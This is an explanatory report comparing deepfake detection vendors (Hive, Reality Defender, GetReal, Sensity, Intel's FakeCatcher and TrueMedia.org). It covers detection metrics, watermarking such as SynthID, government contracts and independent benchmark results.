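# Hive and its competitors in deepfake detection: Reality Defender, GetReal, Sensity, Intel's FakeCatcher and TrueMedia.org

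## What deepfake detectors do and how they are sold

Deepfake detection means judging, usually with software, whether AI made or altered an image, video or sound recording. A deepfake is an AI-made or AI-altered file that passes for real, such as a recording of a politician's cloned voice announcing a withdrawal from a race or a photograph of an event that never happened. Synthetic media is a wider term for anything that AI wholly or partly made, deceptive or not. In *VendorBench-100*, Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues (2026) list the main harms as fraud through impersonated video calls, sexual images of people who did not consent to them, child sexual abuse material and coordinated disinformation. They add that the work of telling real from fake has moved from forensic laboratories to ordinary platforms and institutions, which mostly lack the expertise. Detection companies sell to those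 institutions.

Hive, a content-moderation company, sells deepfake detection. In December 2024 it won a contract from the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys and tests commercial technology for the US military. Its competitors include Reality Defender, GetReal Security, Sensity and the chipmaker Intel, which built a detector called FakeCatcher. TrueMedia.org, a nonprofit, gave its tool away. Comparing the detectors is hard without knowing what their scores mean and which of several different problems each score refers to.

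### How a detector reaches a verdict

A detector is a model that scores how likely a media file is to be AI-made or AI-altered. Its developers train it on a large collection of files whose origin they know, some from cameras and microphones and some from AI tools, until the fakes score high and the real files low. The developers don't specify which clues the model should use, and many of those it learns are statistical traces left by AI tools. For example, many image generators produce a small version of a picture and then enlarge it, which leaves regularities in the pixels that a camera does not.

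In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, Miyachi and Uys (2026) describe in detail a commercial system made by their own company, BitMind. Four neural networks, each trained differently, score an image, and the system combines their scores into one number between 0 and 1. For a video, it samples about sixteen frames, scores them in groups, and gives the most weight to the groups with the most confident scores. The system classifies any image or video that scores above 0.5 as fake.

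That cut-off is the threshold. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026), a survey of the field, treats choosing it as part of evaluating a detector. To see why, suppose a platform checks 1,000 videos, of which 50 are fake. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags 40 of the fakes and 19 of the 950 real videos.

- *Recall* is the share of fakes that the detector catches: 40 out of 50, or 80%.
- The *false positive rate* is the share of real files that it wrongly calls fake: 19 out of 950, or 2%.
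- *Precision* is the share of flagged files that are in fact fake: 40 out of 59, or about 68%.

If the platform raises the threshold to 0.9, the detector might flag only 25 fakes and 2 real videos, which raises precision to 93% and lowers recall to 50%. Precision also depends on how common fakes are among a customer's videos, which no vendor can know. If the same 50 fakes were among 10,000 videos and the threshold were back at 0.5, a 2% false positive rate would produce 199 false alarms, and only about one flag in six would be correct.

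*AUC*, short for "area under the curve", does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that the detector scores a random fake above a random real file, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The example's first batch contains 47,500 possible pairs of one fake video and one real one. If the fake has the higher score in 42,750 of those pairs, the AUC is 0.9.

Deshmukh and colleagues note that commercial detectors come with prominent accuracy figures that outsiders rarely check. Plain accuracy is also the easiest measure to look good on. In the researchers' own test set, 79 of the 100 images are fake, so a program that always answers "fake" would be 79% accurate but have a false positive rate of 100%.

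AUC is harder to game, but a detector with a high AUC can still be useless in practice. BitMind's image model reached an AUC of 0.915 on Deepfake-Eval-2024, TrueMedia.org's collection of suspected deepfakes from the internet. When Miyachi and Uys held the false positive rate to 1%, roughly what a moderator of mostly genuine uploads would want, the model caught 58% of the fakes. The video model had an AUC of 0.822 and caught 24%. The default threshold can also be in the wrong place. On pictures partly repainted by a program called LaMa, the AUC was 0.98 but recall at the 0.5 threshold was 41%, because the repainted pictures tended to score higher than the real ones but often still fell below 0.5. BitMind was testing its own product, so the poor results are more credible than the good ones.

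### Three jobs under one name

Vendors use the term "deepfake detection" for at least three jobs. The simplest to describe is spotting media generated entirely by AI, such as a picture made from a text prompt. The generator produced every pixel, so its traces run through the entire frame.

Detecting an altered face or voice in an otherwise genuine recording is a different problem, because the evidence may be confined to one small area, such as the seam where a new face blends into the old head. Sound also needs separate models. Marketplace's *Deepfake detectors promise to tell truth from AI-generated fiction. Do they work?* (2024) describes a fake video in which Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, appeared to drop out of the Republican primary. TrueMedia.org's tool ran ten models on it, five for the voice and five for the face.

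Another use is catching an impostor during a live call, when somebody imitates another person's face or voice in real time. One widely reported fraud of this kind cost a multinational firm tens of millions of dollars, according to Deshmukh and colleagues. The software has to work quickly on a compressed stream that is still arriving. TrueMedia.org's founder, Oren Etzioni, told Marketplace that his tool took a minute or two per file, which he called close to real time. That is fast enough for a journalist checking a suspicious clip, but too slow for an employee whose apparent boss is on the line asking for a transfer. Errors also do more harm in a live call, because a false alarm accuses a real colleague or customer in the middle of a conversation.

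A good score on one of these jobs is weak evidence about the others. The BitMind image model had an AUC of 0.991 on wholly generated pictures from 21 generators, but only 0.674 on single frames from DFDC, a standard collection of face-swap videos. BitMind's separate model for faces in video, which crops each frame to the face and compares frames over time, scored 0.947 on a subset of DFDC clips. Results also varied within the image model: one of its four networks scored 0.211 on an older set of face swaps, far worse than guessing, while two others scored 0.95. Deshmukh and colleagues attribute the pattern to differences between the statistical traces in face swaps and fully generated images, which mean that a model tuned to one may not work on the other. Neither paper measures performance on live calls. *VendorBench-100* includes stills from live face swaps, but stills don't include the voice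 or test whether a detector can work within the time limit of a live call.

New generators cause problems for the same reason. A detector is trained on files from the generators that existed when its developers collected them, and a tool that builds pictures differently may leave traces absent from those files. BitMind's image model had an AUC of at least 0.999 on 18 of the 21 generators just mentioned, but only 0.856 on Hourglass, which works directly in pixels instead of decoding a compressed version of the picture. Miyachi and Uys suspect that their model relies partly on traces of the decoding step, though they admit that the pattern has exceptions.

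They also tested successive versions of their detector on images from generators that the oldest version had never trained on. The November 2025 version scored 0.842 and the April 2026 version scored 0.902. For video, the score rose from 0.864 to 0.936. The newer versions had trained on output from those generators, so the gain shows the effect of retraining and doesn't indicate how well the detector would handle fakes from a tool that nobody has collected samples of yet. A 2025 study by Richings and colleagues, which they cite, found that detectors trained on data from before 2023 did measurably worse on fakes from 2024 and 2025.

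Ordinary handling also makes detectors less accurate. In one face-swap test, shrinking the images cut the BitMind model's AUC from 0.936 to 0.799, and many pictures are shrunk when they are shared on social media. Some people also edit their fakes until a detector passes them, which is one reason *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* describes the field as an arms race. Customers are therefore paying for upkeep at least as much as for a model, and an accuracy figure is of little use without a date and a description of the test files.

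### The ways of selling

Companies package detection in five main ways:

- **API charged by use.** An API is an interface through which the customer's software sends files to the detector and gets scores back, usually at a price per file or per minute.
- **Software on the customer's own machines.** This suits agencies and banks whose files must not leave the building.
- **Plug-ins for calls and meetings.** The detector runs alongside a video meeting or phone line and warns the people on it.
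- **Expert forensic reports.** Analysts examine a particular file and write up their findings for a court, a newsroom or an investigator.
- **Free public tools.** Anyone can upload a file to a web page and read the result.

Different output formats make it harder to switch between APIs. Before Deshmukh and colleagues could compare five commercial services, they had to convert the results into one format, because some services returned category labels, others scores and others written verdicts. Paid services also compete with open-source detectors, which are free to download, but customers who use these must supply their own hardware and have no vendor to hold responsible for a wrong answer.

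### Marking media when it is made

Companies can also record a file's origin when it is created, rather than infer it later. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes two methods that the company uses together. Content Credentials, built on an industry standard called C2PA, attach signed information about who made a file and how. They can carry a lot of detail, but taking a screenshot or changing the file format can remove them. A watermark is a faint signal in the pixels or sound itself. It holds less information but is more likely to survive such changes. OpenAI's images carry SynthID, a watermark Google DeepMind developed.

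On 7 October 2026 Google opened SynthID.com, where anyone can check for that watermark for free. Kohli (2026), in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, described it as a standalone platform for content from Google's tools and those of its industry partners. Google had offered an earlier version, *SynthID Detector*, to journalists, media professionals and researchers in 2025. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* lists only three partners, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Kakao, with Apple to follow "soon". Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, reports that Google confirmed users must sign in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account. The site also sets daily limits and forbids bulk checking by software, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*.

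Where a watermark exists, finding it is far more reliable than ordinary detection. Rijo cites a paper by DeepMind researchers in which one version of the image watermark reached 99.72% recall at a false positive rate of 0.1%, even after the harshest edits in the test. This is Google's own figure, for a version meant for partners and not for the website. Finding a watermark is also easier than ordinary detection because the generator's owner added the signal that the detector looks for.

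A negative result is much less informative than a positive one. Novak (2026) tested the site in *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes* with a picture he had made with Grok, whose maker is not a partner. The site found no watermark and displayed a warning that the image might still come from a non-partner's tool. Novak expects many people to take such a result as proof that a picture is real, and he is probably right. Watermarks also get lost. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2026) saw Google's checker miss a Google-made image after someone had photographed it on a screen. OpenAI, Meta and TikTok each run a free checker for their own family of tools. Meta's failed on some of Meta's own images after Reuters had cropped them.

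SynthID.com competes most directly with the free public tools and with paid services that journalists and curious readers might have used for an occasional check. The underlying watermark could take more business from detection companies. Much of what platforms want from a detection API is routine labelling of AI pictures whose makers weren't trying to hide anything, and a watermark does this cheaply for pictures from tools that add one. SynthID.com bans bulk checking, so platforms can't use it for this, but OpenAI has let developers build checks for its own output into their software since July 2026. European law also encourages watermarking. Indicator, a publication on digital deception, notes that Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to give AI output a machine-readable mark.

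Watermarks are less useful against fraud and deliberate deception, because a fraudster can choose a tool that doesn't add one. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) calls detectors the "main line of defense" against hostile use of open-source or custom-built models, and a last resort for media that marking has missed. A website for uploaded files can't help during a live call, and a missing watermark doesn't prove to a court or an intelligence analyst that a recording is genuine. Most security work therefore still depends on detectors, forensic reports and call plug-ins.

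A separate Google product may be a bigger threat to Hive and the other API sellers. Google Cloud's *Detect AI-generated images* describes an API that needs no watermark. It looks for pixel artifacts and noise patterns, as the commercial detectors do, and covers images from other companies' models. InfoQ's *Google Expands SynthID Adoption for AI Watermarking, Previews Content Detection API* (2026) lists Shutterstock, Snap and Canva among the businesses trying it, and insurance fraud among its intended uses. Google announced the API in private preview in May 2026, and Google Cloud tells customers not to take down content or punish users based on its output alone. Nvidia also has a detector for AI-generated video that doesn't rely on watermarks, aimed at broadcasters and content moderators. The EBU tried the demonstration version and got mixed results.

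## Hive: from content moderation to defense contracts

Hive, one of the API sellers that Google's new detection service could hurt, sold content moderation before it sold deepfake detection. Its founders, Kevin Guo and Dmitriy Karpman, started a question-and-answer app called Kiwi at Stanford. It began as a class project and grew to over 100 million users, according to Contrary Research, an investor's research service. Guo and Karpman had trouble moderating users' posts and couldn't find an AI model that would help, so they began building their own.

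Hive says it has worked on harmful content since 2017. In December 2024 it said it was analyzing billions of items a month for hundreds of companies, including Reddit, Bluesky and Truth Social. The jobs site Wellfound lists more than $120 million in investment in Hive and a valuation of $2 billion in April 2021. Text-to-image generators were not popular then, so investors were presumably backing the moderation business.

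Hive's content moderation business gave it an easy way to sell deepfake detection. A platform that already sends its uploads to Hive can request an additional score, while a rival has to win a new contract and integrate its software.

Labelled data is a less straightforward advantage. Wellfound's profile credits Hive with more than 5 million contributors who support its labelling. They are plainly valuable for moderation, because almost anyone can say whether a picture contains a gun, but far fewer people can tell whether AI made it. In *Organic or Diffused* (Ha, Passananti et al., 2024), 177 ordinary internet users sorted human art from AI images with 59% accuracy. Developers therefore get most of a detector's labels by running the generators and keeping the output. Hive's experience of building large training sets must help with this, though it's hard to tell from outside how much. In 2024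 its terms of service also let it train on images uploaded to its free web tool, but not on images that customers sent through the paid API.

Hive's listed customers also include Midjourney and Runway, which make image and video generators. They probably buy moderation, since they have to stop people from making abusive images with their products. Hive also sells image generation itself, and its price list includes a rate of $4 per thousand images, so it earns money from both making and detecting synthetic media. This isn't necessarily a conflict of interest. Contact with generator companies could get Hive training samples early, but there seems to be no public evidence that Midjourney or Runway supplies any.

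### Products and prices

*The AI “Antivirus” for Generated Content* (Guo, 2025), a set of slides for a talk in California, lists detectors for AI-made images, video, speech, music and text, and for deepfaked images and video. It also lists tools for moderating text, pictures and sound, finding child sexual abuse material, and recognizing celebrities.

Hive uses the word "deepfake" more narrowly than most people do. Hive (2024) defines a deepfake as a real image or video in which someone has swapped one or more faces, and calls anything a generator made from scratch "AI-generated". Vendors sell detection of both, among other jobs, under one name. Hive has separate models for the two, but its *AI-Generated and Deepfake Content Detection Playground* describes a single API that returns separate scores for generated imagery, swapped faces and AI-made audio. The results still contain fields for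 an "inconclusive" verdict, but those are always zero, so a customer who wants a "not sure" category has to derive one from the scores.

Hive publishes prices for some simpler services. Reading text costs $1.50 per thousand requests in pictures and $0.10 a minute in video. Hive does not seem to publish a price for deepfake detection.

Biometric Update's *DoD awards contract for deepfake detection to Hive* reports that Hive agreed with Nvidia in September 2024 to offer models that customers could run on their own machines. This gave an option to customers who can't send files to Hive's servers. By June 2026, Nvidia's listing for one of those models, *deepfake-image-detection*, was labeled "deprecated" and directed users to another model. Hive may simply have a newer version elsewhere, but the change is still a nuisance for anyone who built a system around the old one.

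### The Pentagon prototype

The Defense Innovation Unit asked companies for deepfake detectors in June 2024. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the unit wanted to buy a commercial product because the market had matured (*Why DIU is looking to speedily buy deepfake-detection technology*, 2024). As an example, the spokesperson cited a voice product from the winner of that year's Innovation Sandbox, a start-up contest at the RSA security conference. The winner was Hive's rival Reality Defender. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, had been building its own detection tools since at least 2019, and the spokesperson described the two efforts as complementary.

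Hive won the contract. The office announced on 5 December 2024 that it would spend $2.4 million over two years on a prototype, according to Perez in the trade outlet MeriTalk. Biometric Update puts the number of candidates at 36, which matches the "35 competing solutions" in Guo's slides plus Hive.

Some coverage confused the contractor with a British company, also called Hive, that sells smart thermostats. Perez called the contractor a London-based smart-home company, as did Smith (2024) in *DOD Selects Hive to Prototype Deepfake Detection, Attribution Tech*. The contractor is based in San Francisco, and its legal name is Castle Global.

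Hive supplied five models for use by the intelligence community:

- one for AI-generated images and video
- one for AI-generated audio
- one for swapped faces in images
- one for swapped faces in video
- a "liveness" model, which judges whether a face belongs to the scene itself or appears on a screen, photograph or painting within it.

None of the five models, not even the liveness model, is described as a tool for catching an impostor on a live call. The DIU had also asked for attribution, which means working out where a fake came from. That isn't the stated purpose of any of the five models, but Hive's image detector can predict which generator made a picture, though not who used it. According to Ha and colleagues, the detector could choose among nine generators when they first tested it and 27 by April 2024.

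The models run offline on the department's own machines. This keeps classified files away from Hive but makes the models harder to maintain, because someone has to install each new version and Hive can't see the models' mistakes and learn from them. Hive did not commit to an update schedule in its announcement, although over a two-year contract, update frequency matters about as much as initial accuracy.

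The award was for a prototype, and a successful prototype can lead to a much larger production contract. The Defense Innovation Unit announced one such contract in *DIU’s Real Time Information Effects Program Moves to Production* (2024), for software that analyzes publicly available information. That project started in 2021 and three years later received a production award worth up to $99 million.

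Hive called its contract "initial", and the two-year term ends in December 2026. Neither Hive nor the DIU appears to have announced an extension, a production contract or any test results. The lack of announcements is probably weak evidence of how the work is going, since intelligence agencies rarely publish reviews of their software and the other project took longer than two years.

The office has also kept looking at other detectors. PeakMetrics and Reality Defender (2025) announced in March that they had jointly won a challenge run by the DIU and Japan's defense ministry.

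The DIU picked Hive from 36 companies, which is some evidence that Hive's detector is good. That evidence is stronger if the DIU ran all the candidates on the same files than if it mainly compared proposals, but it doesn't seem to have published its scoring.

### The Homeland Security trial

In September 2025, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the Department of Homeland Security, awarded Castle Global a smaller federal contract, worth $150,000, for a three-month trial for the Cyber Crimes Center, whose agents investigate child exploitation. HigherGov's *Award Notice* (2025), a contract database's copy of the official notice, records that ICE awarded the contract "on a sole source basis", meaning without competition.

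AI generators can now produce abuse images of children who don't exist, and searching for them takes these agents' time away from real children who may still be in danger. A detector could help agents decide which images to pursue first.

An agency that skips competition has to justify it in writing. According to HigherGov's summary of the redacted filing, ICE argues that Hive was the only source reasonably available because of its "unique capability to detect content with precision". ICE also cites a sharp rise in incidents reported by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. The single-source argument is a bit odd, given that the DIU had found 36 candidates for similar work a year earlier. ICE may have had a narrower task in mind, since Hive already worked with Thorn, a child-safety organization, on detecting abuse material.

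MIT Technology Review reported that the filing also cited a University of Chicago study, which HigherGov's summary leaves out. The study, *Organic or Diffused*, tested detectors on art. For ICE, the worst mistake is a false positive, because it could lead an agent to set aside a photograph of a real child. A low false positive rate on paintings and cartoons is weak evidence that a detector will rarely make that mistake with photographs.

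HigherGov's contract record shows the trial ending on 30 December 2025, with no extension. ICE could have bought a longer license under another contract or dropped the product, and no public result suggests which.

The two contracts are the closest available guide to what Hive charges for detection. ICE paid $50,000 a month. The Pentagon's deal averages $100,000 a month, but that also covered a prototype on the Pentagon's own machines.

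### The University of Chicago study

Ha and colleagues tested whether people or machines could still tell human art from AI images. They collected 280 works by 53 artists in seven styles: anime, cartoon, fantasy, oil and acrylic, photography, sketch and watercolor. To get comparable AI images, they captioned some of the human works with a program and used the captions as prompts for five generators, including Midjourney, DALL-E 3 and Adobe Firefly. This produced 350 images, ten per style from each generator.

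Five detectors then scored the images. Hive, Optic and Illuminarty were commercial products, while DIRE and DE-FAKE came from academic research. The researchers counted scores below 40% as "human" and scores above 60% as "AI", and left out the few in between. They also tested three groups of people.

| Detector or group | Accuracy | False positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hive | 98.0% | 0% | 96.8% |
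| Optic | 90.7% | 24.5% | 98.9% |
| Illuminarty | 72.7% | 67.4% | 95.3% |
| DIRE (most accurate of six versions) | 55.4% | 99.3% | 99.1% |
| DE-FAKE | 50.3% | 41.8% | 44.0% |
| 13 expert artists | 83.0% | 20.8% | 85.4% |
| 3,803 professional artists | 75.3% | 23.5% | 74.6% |
| 177 ordinary users | 59.2% | 40.8% | 59.3% |

Optic detected slightly more of the AI images than Hive did, but it also labeled about a quarter of the human art as AI-generated. Hive mislabeled none of the human art, which makes its result impressive. The sample is small, though. The published percentages for Hive fit a total of 210 human works, not the full 280, and a detector that makes no mistakes on 210 files could still have a true false positive rate of up to about 1.4%, at 95% confidence. On a platform with a million genuine uploads a day, that would be as many as 14,000 false alarms daily.

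Hive's competition in the study was also fairly weak. DIRE's developers had trained it on images of bedrooms, faces and everyday objects. DE-FAKE scored 92% on the kind of image it had trained on and about 50% on art. Illuminarty's creator told the researchers in November 2023 that its model had gone six months without an update. The study didn't test Reality Defender, GetReal, Sensity or Intel's FakeCatcher.

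Hive mistook 11 AI images for human work, six of them from Firefly, the newest of the major generators. Ha and colleagues suspect that Hive had less Firefly output to train on. Even if every image from these generators contains a pattern for those who know where to look, as Guo told MIT Technology Review, Hive's model must first learn each new generator's pattern.

In the paper's tests, some alterations meant to fool the detector made Hive miss far more AI images, although it still rarely labeled human art as AI-generated. Ben Zhao, one of the paper's authors, has also warned that the detector can be circumvented. Hive became harder to fool between April and June 2024, which suggests that the company was working on the problem. Expert artists missed fewer of the altered images than Hive did, because they look for mistakes in technique rather than statistical traces. Pairing Hive with one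 expert cut its misses on altered images by more than half. On unaltered images, the same pairing did worse than Hive alone because the experts mistook some human art for AI-generated images.

Hive has put the study to broader use. In April 2025 Guo presented his slides to California's Fair Political Practices Commission, which regulates campaigns in the state. One slide, about an "antivirus" against the misuse of AI and deepfakes, displays the words "Hive is the clear winner" and credits the University of Chicago. In the paper, the sentence continues "among all five detectors", and the test covered only still images. A campaign regulator mostly has to worry about cloned voices and doctored footage of candidates. Ha and colleagues state in a footnote that they did not focus on telling deepfakes from real photographs, and that they included photography as art and not as a record of events.

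The slide's other claim, that Hive outperformed human experts, is true of the unaltered art. Hive goes further in its press release, promising "unmatched detection accuracy" without giving a figure. The Chicago result is better evidence because outsiders produced it and published their method, but it measures only how well Hive's early-2024 model recognized AI art. Deepfake-Eval-2024, TrueMedia.org's collection of suspected deepfakes, in which Hive also had a part, comes closer to what the commission needed to know.

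## Reality Defender, GetReal, Sensity and Intel's FakeCatcher

Reality Defender sells only deepfake detection, whereas Hive added it to a business that already had customers. Reality Defender had to wait several years for a market. Its chief executive, Ben Colman, recalls in AWS's *Reality Defender vs the deepfake era* that it began as a nonprofit research project with a tool to catch deepfakes in the 2020 US election. He says there were none to catch. It became a company in 2021, and its main business is now protecting banks, other large companies and governments from impersonation.

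### Reality Defender

Reality Defender, a New York company with 55 employees, makes detectors for voices, video and images. Customers can use them through an API or a web page, or install them on their own machines. The main selling point is live detection. In a bank's call center, the software scores the caller's voice during the conversation and passes the result to the bank's existing fraud tools. It also works with Zoom and Teams meetings.

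Many banks verify callers by comparing their voices with stored recordings. Reality Defender instead looks for signs that a machine produced the voice, so it doesn't need a recording of the real customer. However, it can't detect a fraudster who speaks in his own voice.

Several models examine each file or call at once, and the system combines their scores. Alex Lisle, the company's chief technology officer, argues in *Why Lab Benchmarks Fail Real-World Deepfake Detection* that this makes the system much harder to fool, because a fake edited to get past one model still has to get past the others. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on the models making different mistakes. If they were all trained on the same older fakes, they may all miss the same new one.

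Reality Defender raised $15 million in 2023, in a round led by the venture firm DCVC. A year later it expanded the round to $33 million, according to Biometric Update's *Reality Defender expands series A to $33M, integrated by Accenture*. Illuminate Financial led the expansion, joined by Accenture, IBM Ventures and Booz Allen Ventures. The bank BNY, Samsung Next and Fusion Fund bought stakes in 2025, and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG LLP bought a minority stake in September 2026. The 2025 and 2026 investors did not disclose what they paid, so the amount the company has raised since 2024 and its valuation are not public.

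Some of these investors can also sell the product. Accenture agreed to include it in its own deepfake detection service, and KPMG plans to use it in its cyber and fraud work, as Umesh (2026) reports in *KPMG LLP acquires stake in deepfake detection business Reality Defender*. This matters to such a small company because a large bank won't let an unfamiliar start-up listen to its customers' calls without a long security review. Colman told AWS that his clients keep asking for proof that the company and its suppliers are secure. A consultancy that already works for the bank can make the detector part of a larger project, and it has far more salespeople than Reality Defender. Reality Defender also reaches customers through other software companies, including ZeroFox, which tracks online impersonation and added the detector to its platform in 2026.

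AWS names JP Morgan, Accenture and Booz Allen Hamilton as customers, but Accenture and Booz Allen's venture arm are also investors, so their use of the product is weaker evidence of its quality than a purchase by a company with no stake in it. KPMG has a similar conflict of interest, because it advises clients on fraud and owns part of a company whose product it may recommend to them.

The details of Reality Defender's government work are harder to establish. AWS mentions US and UK agencies without naming them, and Reality Defender's *Press Kit* (2025) describes helping a senior official in an unnamed NATO country disprove deepfake videos. The best-documented case is the US-Japan challenge it won with PeakMetrics in March 2025. PeakMetrics' software tracks how claims spread online, and Reality Defender's software checks whether the accompanying recordings and pictures are AI-made.

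*U.S.-Japan Global Innovation Challenge*, the official guide from the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) and ATLA, calls the event a "joint prize challenge" that would end with companies pitching in Japan. ATLA is the Japanese defense ministry's procurement agency. Sakana AI, a Japanese company that also won, says there were 60 entrants and three awards. No public contract for Reality Defender seems to have followed. DIU had given its own deepfake detection contract to Hive three months earlier. The win shows that military experts liked the idea of combining the two products, but a pitch contest is a poor test of a detector's error rates.

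According to the company's press kit, its software detected deepfakes in the call center of one of the world's largest banks "with 99.99% accuracy". The press kit doesn't name the bank, and the case study is available only on request. The figure is also not very useful, because if one call in 10,000 were a deepfake, software that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate too. Lisle himself warns buyers about vendors who show them a slide with "99% accuracy" on it, and advises them to ask for the false positive rate on real traffic, which the press kit doesn't give.

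Reality Defender's results have varied widely in outside tests. In *Fit for Purpose* (2025), a comparison of commercial tools on real political deepfakes, it had the highest overall accuracy, 93.5%, and an AUC of 0.958. In Podonos' *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*, which mixed real English speech with cloned voices from commercial tools, it missed only 3.6% of the fakes but labeled 53.7% of the real recordings as fake.

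The Podonos result needs some caution because Reality Defender rejected clips that were too short, so its score covers 3,745 of the 4,524 recordings. Such lopsided errors can also come from a threshold that is too low for the material, which a bank could adjust. Podonos has also worked with Resemble AI, whose detector came first in that edition. Still, voice is the center of Reality Defender's business, and the result is much worse than a buyer would expect from its marketing. The software also took about 1.5 times the length of each recording to process it. That would be too slow for a live call, though the company's call-center product may run differently from the version Podonos tested.

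### GetReal Security

GetReal Security grew out of digital forensics, the examination of recordings and pictures as evidence. Hany Farid, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, developed the company over two years with the venture firm Ballistic Ventures. Much of Farid's academic work is on finding physical inconsistencies in images. For example, the lines joining objects to their shadows should all lead back to the same light source, and parallel lines in a scene should appear to meet at a single point. A generator that has learned what pictures look like, without any explicit model of the scene, can get these wrong. An analyst can also draw the lines on the picture and show them to a judge, which isn't possible with only a score from a neural network.

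GetReal combines forensic analysis with automatic detection. SecurityWeek's *GetReal Security Raises $17.5 Million to Tackle Gen-AI Threats* describes software that checks images, sound and video, along with training for security teams and an incident response service that offers forensic analysis. A company that suspects someone impersonated its finance director could therefore get a quick score from the software and a considered opinion from the forensic service.

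By July 2026 GetReal was selling a broader platform with four parts, according to a press release (GetReal Security, 2026): deepfake detection, continuous identity verification, forensic threat intelligence and automatic enforcement of a customer's security rules during calls. Its chief executive, Matthew Moynahan, argues that detecting deepfakes is no longer enough. Reality Defender, by contrast, describes itself as "detection-only" and leaves identity checks to other companies' products. GetReal's approach has an advantage if detectors fall behind generators, because an identity check can still work when the fake looks perfect. But it also puts GetReal in competition with established identity companies.

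GetReal raised $17.5 million in March 2025. Forgepoint Capital led the round, and the other investors included Ballistic, Cisco Investments, Capital One Ventures and In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology on behalf of the US intelligence community. In-Q-Tel's investment suggests that intelligence agencies are interested in the product, but GetReal does not seem to have announced a government contract. The company says banks, government organizations, multinationals and media companies use its products, but it did not name any of them in the funding announcement.

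GetReal also doesn't seem to publish a headline accuracy figure. That is better than publishing a meaningless one, but buyers have to rely on their own trials and on Farid's reputation.

"I feel like I'm going blind," Farid told the New York Times in June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Deepfakes Leave Digital Forensics Expert Doubting His Abilities* (2026). He had begun to fail the tests he uses in his research on whether people can tell real media from fakes. This is bad news for anyone who hopes to spot deepfakes by eye, but it is less damaging to GetReal, because forensic investigations rely on measurements as well as first impressions, and Farid told his students that he was still confident in his investigations.

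Speed worries him more. He said that the average social media post has a half-life of under 90 seconds and that "within 20 minutes, the whole ballgame's basically over". An expert report that takes hours can still help a court, or a company deciding whether to call the police, but it comes too late to stop a fake from spreading or to help an employee on a live call. For those jobs, GetReal depends on its software, as its competitors do.

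### Sensity

Sensity started in Amsterdam in 2018 as Deeptrace and changed its name in 2020. It first became known for counting deepfakes. In *The State of Deepfakes* (2019), Henry Ajder, Giorgio Patrini (the company's founder) and colleagues counted 14,678 deepfake videos online, 96% of them pornographic. Journalists and politicians repeated that percentage for years, often without giving its date. In 2020 the company's researchers exposed a network on the messaging app Telegram where users could submit a photo of a clothed woman and get back a fake nude. They found that users had publicly shared such images of more than 100,000 women.

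The company later turned to fraud prevention, particularly for the checks banks use when somebody opens an account online. The applicant typically photographs an identity card and then shows their face to the camera. In 2022 Sensity's researchers put a fake face on the card and the same face on the live video. They reported that nine of the ten identity-check products they tested were vulnerable. Sensity had an interest in the result because it was selling a defense against this attack, but it also released its attack software so that banks and their suppliers could try it themselves.

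Sensity's products detect face swaps, wholly generated images and cloned voices. Customers can upload files to a website, connect through an API or run the software on their own machines, and they can get a report of the evidence for a verdict. Sensity markets its products to police, intelligence agencies, newsrooms and identity-checking companies. It therefore competes with Hive for government work on stored files and with GetReal for forensic reports.

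Much less public information is available about Sensity than about the two American start-ups. It doesn't seem to have announced a funding round on their scale or a government contract with a named agency and a price. It has advertised accuracy of around 98%, but without a published test that outsiders could repeat, so the figure deserves no more trust than Reality Defender's. Sensity's early research is good evidence that its staff knew where deepfakes were circulating and how attackers used them, but it doesn't show how well the current detector works.

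### Intel's FakeCatcher

Most detectors look for traces that an AI tool has left behind, but FakeCatcher looks for a pulse, which a real face should have and a fake might lack. Each heartbeat pushes blood into the vessels under the skin. Blood absorbs green light especially well, so the face changes color with every beat, too slightly for people to see but enough for a camera to record.

Umur Ciftci, Ilke Demir and Lijun Yin described the method in *FakeCatcher* (2020). Ciftci and Yin were at Binghamton University, and Demir went on to lead the work at Intel. It has five main steps:

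1. The software finds the face in each frame and follows it through a short segment of video, a few seconds long.
2. It straightens the face into a standard shape and divides it into 32 small regions.
3. In each region, it measures how the average color changes from frame to frame, which gives 32 faint pulse signals.
4. It arranges the signals, and the frequencies that they contain, into a single image that works as a map of the pulse across the face.
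5. A neural network classifies each map as real or fake, and the software combines the results from all the segments into one verdict.

Comparing regions is important because the same heart drives every signal in a real face, so the signals from the cheeks and the area around the nose should rise and fall in a related way. A face generator makes each frame look convincing, but nothing in that process requires it to keep these tiny changes consistent.

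Intel announced a real-time version of FakeCatcher in November 2022, saying it was 96% accurate and could run up to 72 detection streams at once on a single server processor. The 96% matches the best result in the paper, which came from FaceForensics, an early research collection of altered faces. Accuracy was 91% on videos the researchers had gathered from the internet. Neither figure measures how often FakeCatcher would label a real video as fake.

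In July 2023, James Clayton of the BBC tested FakeCatcher on about a dozen clips of Donald Trump and Joe Biden for *Intel's deepfake detector tested on real and fake videos*. It caught all but one of the fakes, most of which were real videos with a changed mouth and voice, but it also labeled several of the real videos fake. The software had more trouble detecting blood flow in more pixelated videos. It also didn't analyze audio, so a genuine voice couldn't help it identify a video as real.

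Demir told the BBC that the system was being cautious, and that flagging some real videos was better than missing fakes. That may be right for an analyst who checks every flag by hand, but it is wrong for a newsroom or a platform, where most videos are real and many are badly compressed. A dozen clips are far too few to estimate an error rate, but the failure is what one would expect from the method. FakeCatcher relies entirely on small differences in color, which compression discards because people don't notice them. Measuring pulse by camera also tends to work less well on darker skin, so false positives could be more common for darker-skinned people.

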